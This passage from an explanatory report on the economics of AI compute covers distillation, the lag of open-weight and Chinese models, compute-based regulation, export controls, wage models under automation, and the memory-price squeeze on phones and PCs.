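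The third way, usually called distillation, is to train on a stronger model's answers. This mainly helps developers who are behind, and it takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The method works less well for much smaller models. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while models trained on its answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

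Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it. The measured lags fit that guess. A developer that has a tenth of the leader's computation and trails by seven months gets about 2.5 times as much out of each operation as the formula assumes. One that trails by only four months gets nearly five times as much, though some of that is probably due to benchmark tuning.

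A lag in months is also a poor guide to when an open model becomes good enough to use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it got in January 2025. They consider the open models of mid-2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The lag on Epoch AI's index was about the same in both periods.

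### Running a model at home

In August 2025, someone with a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

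This is possible in large part because a model's weights can be stored in shorter numbers. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers but only 16 gigabytes in 4-bit ones, which fit easily in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Small models also improved until one that fits on the card could do what a data-centre model had done the year before, so the card didn't need to get much cheaper.

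Someone who downloads a model this way can use it but can't produce the next one. Developing a model like EXAONE still takes a company with a cluster, and if those companies stopped releasing weights, people at home would have only the models they had already downloaded. Companies do change their minds about this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first.

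### Who owns the chips?

Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated while computation got cheaper. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, three-quarters of it in its own TPUs.

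Ownership shares don't measure who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent most of them from cloud companies. A university can in principle rent from the same companies, so concentrated ownership is not much of a barrier when chips are plentiful. In a shortage, a few companies decide who gets chips, and they have good reason to prefer a customer who signs a five-year contract for 24,000 of them.

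The price rises of 2026 probably hurt small buyers most. Suppose a university group has a $1 million grant for computation and rents H100s on one-year contracts. In October 2025, at $1.70 an hour, the grant would have bought about 590,000 chip-hours, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. In March 2026, at $2.35 an hour, it would have bought 28% less, undoing about a year of hardware progress. At the median advertised price in October 2026, $3.53 an hour, it would have bought less than half as much as a year earlier.

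A large developer that had signed a three-year contract in 2025 paid nothing extra in the meantime and could raise more money if needed, whereas a research grant usually stays the same size whatever chips cost. The grant calculation doesn't show how many projects universities or small firms dropped. Groups with their own clusters were also protected for as long as their chips kept working.

Small firms that only use models had a better year, because token prices fell while the price of renting chips rose. Cheaper access to finished models doesn't help much with research on how training works, or with checking a leading developer's claims about it. Researchers need to run their own experiments for that, and some effects appear only in large ones.

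### Dangerous abilities spread too

The same two effects apply to abilities that could do harm. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to discover most of these abilities first, and developers who are less careful or harder to monitor to gain them later. During that delay, a leading developer can warn the government, and defenders can use the better model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable one.

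Open-weight models' lag in hacking has shortened since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks set by AISI as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

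In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At a lag of four to seven months, open models would have reached similar ability between August and November. AISI cautions that the earlier lag doesn't predict whether open models can repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

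Computation is already too cheap for its price to stop most attackers. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Doubling the price of chips would hardly deter someone prepared to commit a crime. Whether a model's weights are public matters far more, because the developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, while nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

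A better model doesn't always make defence possible. In biology, an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Some biological models also need very little computation. The original AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so monitoring only the largest training runs would miss models like it.

### Rules that count operations

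The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

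At the full cost of running H100s, estimated earlier at $155 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can reach the European threshold for about $16 million. If costs fall about threefold by the end of 2030, as in the middle case for price-performance, that amount drops to about $5 million. Cheaper hardware will therefore bring more developers under the law, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

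Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a very capable model stay below the threshold. Estimates from Epoch AI show that this has already happened:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
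| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 but used a fifth as much computation, so only GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4 with around a ninetieth of the computation. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but Grok 4's would have to be wrong by a factor of five to move it to a different column.

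Both laws allow for changes. The European Commission can amend the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. But it isn't obvious whether a threshold should go up or down. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, and algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ should fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. If the aim is to catch only the largest models, and the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, it should rise over the same period to about 7 × 10²⁷, which is about 2,000 times higher than the first figure.

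One option is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. This keeps the number of regulated developers manageable, but it exempts models with dangerous abilities once those abilities become cheap to develop. Another is to regulate by company size, as California partly does, though that would miss a small company that releases the weights of a powerful model. A third, which Amodei favours, is to test what models can do. Ability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but developers can test for it only once a model exists, and the tests can miss some abilities.

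Operation counts remain useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate them before training starts. Pilz and colleagues also suggest monitoring large clusters and requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. They argue that these measures address the most severe risks only temporarily, since the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. A regulator could use the operation count to decide whose models to test first, then rely on the test results. The Commission's power to designate smaller models allows something like this, if the Commission has enough staff to find them.

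### Export controls as a price difference

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but some reach the country anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million on the Chinese black market in October 2026. With computation per dollar growing 1.4-fold a year, a buyer who pays 4.7 times the normal price loses about four and a half years of hardware progress.

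Few Chinese companies pay that much for most of their computing, because renting abroad costs far less. If the rack holds eight chips, as its price suggests, renting the same chips continuously at the late-November index price of $7.19 per chip per hour would take over five years to cost $2.8 million. Tencent has a deal with the cloud company Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, and Moonshot has discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users.

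Chinese firms were also finding it harder to rent computing power abroad. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, though it hasn't confirmed the rule. Under one proposal, Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. In early November, American law still gave regulators little power over rentals abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which would change that, had passed the House but not the Senate. By the end of the month, new US controls had led some Asian data centres to look for American customers instead.

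US export controls explain only part of the price difference. An eight-chip H200 server cost over $900,000 in China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier, even though the US licenses H200 sales case by case. H200 rental prices outside China had also risen about 160% since January, so the worldwide shortage may account for much of the increase. The Chinese government added to the scarcity by withholding approval for large imports, which reportedly left about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

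### Chinese chips

Chinese companies can't make enough chips to replace the ones they can't import. Huawei expects to produce 1.6 million AI chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million between them, and Cambricon 300,000. Total supply could reach 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million. Even if all of those chips were as fast as an H100, which is probably generous, a year's supply would equal about two months of world sales at the late-2025 rate.

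Huawei doesn't disclose what its chips cost to make, but the cost is probably high because Chinese foundries can't buy EUV machines and need repeated exposures instead. That may not matter much to buyers. If the two dies in Nvidia's B200 cost three times as much, the chip would cost about $8,100 to produce instead of $6,400, which is still only a quarter of what Nvidia charges. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore have very poor yields and still sell at a profit. Poor yields do more harm by reducing the number of chips each factory can supply.

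Chinese companies are buying whatever the export rules permit. They have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 and ordered over 6 million of a new permitted card, the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for more than half of the order, and their share comes to over $35 billion at about $11,400 a card. Nvidia may make fewer than 3 million of the cards in 2027. The card can't replace a B300, which reads memory 5.7 times as fast and has the fast links needed to combine many chips.

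### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese developers, but by months and not years so far. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. If the controls have halved the effective computation available to a typical Chinese developer, the formula for the lag suggests that they have added about four months to it.

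Chinese developers might have trailed anyway. MiniMax and Zhipu have much smaller budgets than OpenAI or Anthropic and couldn't match them even at normal prices. But supply seems to limit ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent more than money does, since they are trying to spend $35 billion on cards that are far from the best.

The lag also hasn't clearly grown since 2023, despite the export controls. Distillation and rented chips are plausible reasons, and both depend on access to American products. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the lag may be growing. Epoch AI thinks the lag is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. It is less sure about what happens after that.

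Benchmark lags reflect only some of the controls' effects. A company that is short of chips can still train one good model by using most of its chips, but it may then have too few left to serve many customers or run many experiments. Moonshot wanted its European chips for inference, which suggests that serving users was already a problem. If AI starts to do much of the research, having fewer chips to run it on would also slow development of the next model.

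In the long run, the controls could strengthen the Chinese chip industry. A buyer facing a $2.8 million price for a B300 rack has a strong reason to accept Huawei's less familiar software, and each sale helps pay for new factories. Many Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's weaker cards because most of their code runs on its CUDA platform. If shortages force them to rewrite that code, Nvidia may not win them back even if the controls end.

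## What does the price of computation do to wages, growth and consumers?

Cheaper computation helps an economy produce more, but it also lowers the most that employers will pay people for work AI can do. In 2026, however, the cost of renting computing power rose, which made AI labour more expensive. Competition for memory chips contributed to that rise and also raised the price of phones and laptops.

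### How much more do people buy?

Economists measure how buyers respond to a price change with the price elasticity of demand. This is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price, ignoring the minus sign. If the elasticity is constant:

> quantity = constant × price^(−elasticity)
>
> spending = constant × price^(1 − elasticity)

Suppose a company sells 100 billion tokens a day at $2 per million, which brings in $200,000. Better software then doubles the number of tokens each chip produces in an hour, and the company halves its price:

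| Elasticity | Tokens sold per day | Daily spending | Chip-hours, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 billion | $141,000 | 0.71× |
| 1.5 | 283 billion | $283,000 | 1.41× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy more tokens but spend less, and the company needs fewer chips. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending and chip use both rise by 41%, even though each token needs half as much chip time. This rise in chip use is called the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

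The evidence on how demand for AI services responds to price is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that overall demand is inelastic, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by less than 1%. Businesses keep paying for expensive models when the work is important, while hobbyists and people running automated pipelines look for cheap ones. The study also found some evidence of a Jevons effect, because people used very cheap, fast models for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. But a Jevons effect requires an elasticity above 1, and token use rises as prices fall even when the elasticity is 0.5, so higher use alone doesn't establish it. Expensive models also tend to be better, which can make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

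Token prices fell by nearly 60% in the six months to November 2026, so usage had to grow 2.5-fold for spending on tokens to stay the same. Observer reported that usage climbed. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate of tenfold growth a year implies that usage grew about 3.2-fold in six months, so spending probably rose by about a quarter. Some of the growth in usage would have happened without a price cut, because models improved and people began using agents for longer tasks.

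The Jevons effect is also one explanation for the rise in chip rents, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). It says more efficient chips and models made AI worth using for more kinds of work, which increased demand for chips. This requires an elasticity of demand above 1. Better models would also have raised rents and chip use, so we can't tell from the rise in rents how much the fall in token prices contributed.

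### Does greater efficiency save electricity?

When an efficiency gain leads to more use, energy researchers call the extra use a rebound. The size of the rebound depends on how much the gain lowers the full cost of computation, and electricity accounts for only about $0.11 of the $2.21 it costs to run an H100 for an hour.

If a new chip needs half as much electricity per operation and is otherwise the same, the cost of an operation falls by about 2.5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people use only about 4% more computation, so electricity use still falls by 48%. If the full cost halves while the electricity per operation stays the same, electricity use rises to 2.8 times its original level. Cheaper hardware and software, together with growing budgets, therefore threaten energy savings more than improvements in chip efficiency do.

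The effect is different where electricity is scarce. The owner of a data centre with a fixed power connection will usually use all the power it can supply, so more efficient chips provide more computation but don't save electricity. OpenAI, for example, got about a third more computation from each unit of power every year in 2024 and 2025. If it had kept the amount of computation the same, each year's improvement would have cut its power needs by about a quarter.

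### Could cheap computing accelerate growth?

Models of whole economies have a similar threshold. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asks whether better computing could make economic growth accelerate sharply. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input, such as labour, with another, such as computers. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take a growing share of the economy's income as they get cheaper, but if it is below 1, their share shrinks and the inputs they can't replace increasingly limit growth.

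The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation from the 2015 version of the paper. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. A simplified version, in which the capital stock grows as fast as output, shows why:

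> growth = 10% × capital's share of income ÷ labour's share of income

Output grows 5% a year when capital receives a third of all income, 10% when it receives half, and 40% when it receives four-fifths. Capital's share keeps rising because the elasticity is above 1. If it were 0.8, the share would fall and growth would slow.

Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear if an economy is approaching such an acceleration, but he found the opposite for four of them. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down when it should have been speeding up. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

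The tests are good evidence that decades of cheaper computers had not made economic growth accelerate. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do a researcher's job, because the data predate modern language models. They also measure the whole economy, so a rapid change in one small industry might not show up for years.

### Wages as automation spreads

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over more complex tasks. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a threshold, only people can do the rest, and the threshold rises as computation grows. The tasks complement each other, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

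Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks only people can do. It also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which lowers wages. With the paper's starting values, the wage is about 1.40 units when machines can do 61% of tasks. If nobody built more machines, it would fall to 1.17 at 70% and 0.62 at 80%. At 82%, it would reach 0.50, the point at which an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

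Investment works against this fall, because workers become scarce again when there are more machines for each of them. The long-run result depends on how quickly automation uses up the remaining tasks:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to 0.50 |

The table assumes that some tasks always remain. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation automates a fifth of the remaining tasks. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, as it roughly has at the frontier, automation proceeds at a continuous rate of 22% a year and wages collapse. If it grows by only 26% a year, a tenfold increase takes ten years, and wages rise by about 4.5% a year.

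If human tasks can only be so complex, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate this over 20 years and over five years. In the five-year version, wages collapse after about three years, while output eventually grows 18% a year. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around year nine as investment catches up.

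The thresholds depend on an assumed economy that could grow 18% a year if machines did all the work, far faster than any large economy grows now, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that the same technology can raise or lower wages depending on how quickly it arrives.

Korinek and Suh also consider production that needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, because the shortage holds back investment. But wages would keep growing after machines could do everything if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges.

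### What does an AI worker cost?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computation. Employers then have a limit on what they will pay a person:

> highest wage = computation needed to do the same work × price of computation

Wages don't fall to zero, because when a person does a job, the computation that could have replaced them is available for other uses.

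The limit in dollars depends on how many chip-hours it takes to replace an hour of human work. Nobody has a reliable figure for most jobs, so the table tries three. It uses the H100's one-year contract price from October 2025, its implied rental price from late November 2026, and the list price at Nebius, a cloud company, from October 2026:

| H100-hours per hour of human work | At $1.70 | At $2.95 | At $4.50 |
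|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.43 | $0.74 | $1.13 |
| 4 | $6.80 | $11.80 | $18.00 |
| 40 | $68 | $118 | $180 |

The lowest row is plausible for simple writing, because many users share each chip. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) cites a top speed of about 150 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 90 cents per million tokens. An hour of constant use at that speed would have cost 49 cents. An agent that uses a much larger model, reads long documents and tries several approaches could need many times as much computation.

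In this calculation, scarce computing protects workers by making AI more expensive. Nebius raised its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). For a customer paying that rate, a worker whom four chips could replace became worth employing at up to $18.00 an hour, up from $15.40. At $2.95 per chip-hour, a worker who costs $30 an hour is cheaper than an AI that needs more than about ten chip-hours to do an hour of the worker's job. At $1.70, the worker is cheaper only if the AI needs nearly 18 or more.

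Chips may also be the smaller part of a job's cost. If an AI needs one chip-hour, rented for $2.95, and a person paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking the result, the chip and the checking together cost $7.95. Halving the rent would then save only 19%. Reliability matters more for jobs like this, since fewer errors would reduce the time people spend checking.

How abruptly wages change depends on whether computation or know-how is scarce. If AI can do a task but chips are expensive, employers automate gradually as computation gets cheaper, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If chips are plentiful and developers discover how to automate a task, its workers can lose income suddenly. The 2026 shortage resembles the gradual case, though a sharp fall in chip rental prices could make many postponed projects worthwhile at once.

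### Would people still have valuable work?

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may never be worth automating.

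Fortune (2026) summarised this as most jobs not being important enough to replace, which sounds more reassuring than the model is. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may survive in this way, and it would pay less than the cost of the computation needed to automate it, since employers would otherwise automate it.

He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers elsewhere would have to offer them at least as much as they could earn there. This argument applies to workers as a group, and people whose skills suddenly become easy to copy could still lose a great deal.

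Even so, labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model, because computing power keeps growing faster than the human population. He uses estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low end, 8 billion people have about 1,400 times the computing power of the world's AI chips in late 2026. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match human computing power in about eight years, or in about 12 at the high end. At that point, labour could receive at most half of all income in the model. These dates are very rough, since nobody knows how brain speed translates into useful work.

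The most basic objection is that AI may never be able to do some tasks. The cost of computation would then not cap pay for those tasks, which could rise as the rest of the economy grew. Customers may also insist that a person do certain work. Restrepo replies that enough computation could make up for the lack of a human touch, for example by giving a patient a superhuman team of specialists. That is persuasive for medicine but much less so for the work of a priest or an athlete, where customers are paying for a person to do it.

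Resources other than computation are a more serious problem for the claim about total wages. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a common comparison in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that the stronger side would still gain from trade, but it may also want resources the weaker side uses, such as the land under an ants' nest. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone without AI would have to compete for such inputs, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. In 2026, makers of phones and laptops were already competing with AI companies for memory.

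### Who pays for the memory?

Phone makers shipped 255.3 million units in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026). Counterpoint, which counts shipments differently, reported a 20% fall, to the lowest third-quarter total since 2012 (The Indian Express' *Global smartphone shipments record worst third quarter in 14 years*, 2026). PC shipments fell 20% to 22%, depending on the research firm.

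Few analysts expected a fall this large. In December 2025, Counterpoint forecast a drop of only 2.1% in phone shipments in 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *Global Smartphone Shipments To Dip In 2026, Says Counterpoint Research*, 2025). It correctly expected phones under about $200 to be affected most.

Rising memory and storage costs add proportionally more to the price of cheap devices. Mynavi News' *世界PC出荷が約20%減、メモリ・SSDの価格高騰が直撃* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Omdia for a PC that sold for $699 in early 2025. Its parts cost $435 then and $699 by the third quarter of 2026, before assembly, shipping or any profit. Memory and storage rose from about $70 to $294, accounting for $224 of the $264 increase. If the manufacturer kept the same margin in dollars, the PC would now sell for $963, or 38% more. On a $2,000 laptop with the same memory and storage, the extra $224 would add only 11%.

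The companies that sell expensive phones therefore lost far fewer sales:

| Company | Phone shipments, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 million | −5.8% |
| Apple | 57.3 million | −4.0% |
| Xiaomi | 30.7 million | −29.2% |
| OPPO | 25.6 million | −34.5% |
| vivo | 19.1 million | −31.5% |
| Others | 64.8 million | −32.5% |

Samsung and Apple together accounted for only 6 million of the 72 million missing phones. In India, the average price of a tablet rose 15% in the second quarter, and sales of tablets under 20,000 rupees fell 43%, according to Free Press Journal's *Global PC Shipments Fall 22.4% To 55.4 Million In Q3 2026* (2026). Poorer buyers had the fewest alternatives, since many manufacturers cut their cheapest models. Other buyers kept their old devices longer or bought refurbished ones.

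People who upgrade their own computers faced higher memory prices directly. Prices rose by as much as 500%, and 128 gigabytes of DDR5 reached $3,399, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026).

Memory prices explain only part of the fall in PC shipments. IDC says manufacturers and shops stocked up early in the year to avoid price increases, then ordered less in the third quarter. Gartner, another research firm, attributes the fall more to high prices and to manufacturers using scarce parts for expensive models. Both explanations can be right, because the early orders were a response to rising memory prices.

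Memory makers gained the most. DRAM buyers spent roughly $150 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier and got hardly any more memory. Much of the extra money came from cloud companies, but phone and PC buyers paid the same suppliers. Samsung benefited both from selling memory at the higher prices and from having a more secure supply for its own phones.

Some of the people who lost out also gained from cheaper AI. A programmer may pay more for a laptop but save even more on tokens, but someone who wanted a $150 phone and rarely uses AI gets little in return.

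IDC expects no recovery in phone shipments before 2028, and Omdia expects PC shipments to fall another 7% in 2027. But Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, expects PC prices to fall by late 2027 as Chinese factories add memory capacity, and says others are exaggerating the shortage to protect memory makers' margins. Chen has an interest too, since Acer would benefit from cheaper memory.

### Should governments pay for chip factories?

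Governments already subsidise chip factories. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a tax credit that initially covered 25% of the cost of a factory.

A subsidy for processor factories would do little to lower prices for AI buyers. On a $29 billion plant that makes 50,000 wafers a month, a 25% credit is worth $7.25 billion, or about $2,400 per wafer when spread over five years of production. That is about $120 for a chip the size of the B200, or 0.4% of the B200's price, and about $4 for a phone processor. The foundry or the chip designer could also keep the saving instead of passing it on to buyers.

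New memory factories would help consumers more, but memory makers have record profits and strong reasons to build without subsidies. If a government gave the same $7.25 billion to each of five factories, and companies would have built four of them anyway, the public would spend about $36 billion to get one extra $29 billion factory. Governments that compete for the same plant can also pay to change its location without adding to the world's supply.

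Timing is another problem. A factory that a government funds in late 2026 can't make phones cheaper in 2027. If it opens after the shortage ends, it could push memory prices down further, which would help buyers but leave its owners asking for more support.

The better argument for subsidies is that they can act as insurance. If a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, the damage would spread far beyond TSMC and its customers, and private companies have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. A government could justify paying for some spare capacity elsewhere even if the chips made there cost more in normal years. The subsidy should depend on whether the factory could supply essential users in an emergency. A plant outside Taiwan would provide much less protection if it still needed parts, packaging or materials from there.

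Taxpayers could also ask for a share of the profits. Restrepo suggests treating computation as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns broadly, because most income in his model eventually goes to the owners of computing power. Public shares in subsidised factories would be a modest version of this, but they would capture only part of the gains from AI, since Nvidia earns far more from a B200 than the foundry that makes its processor dies.
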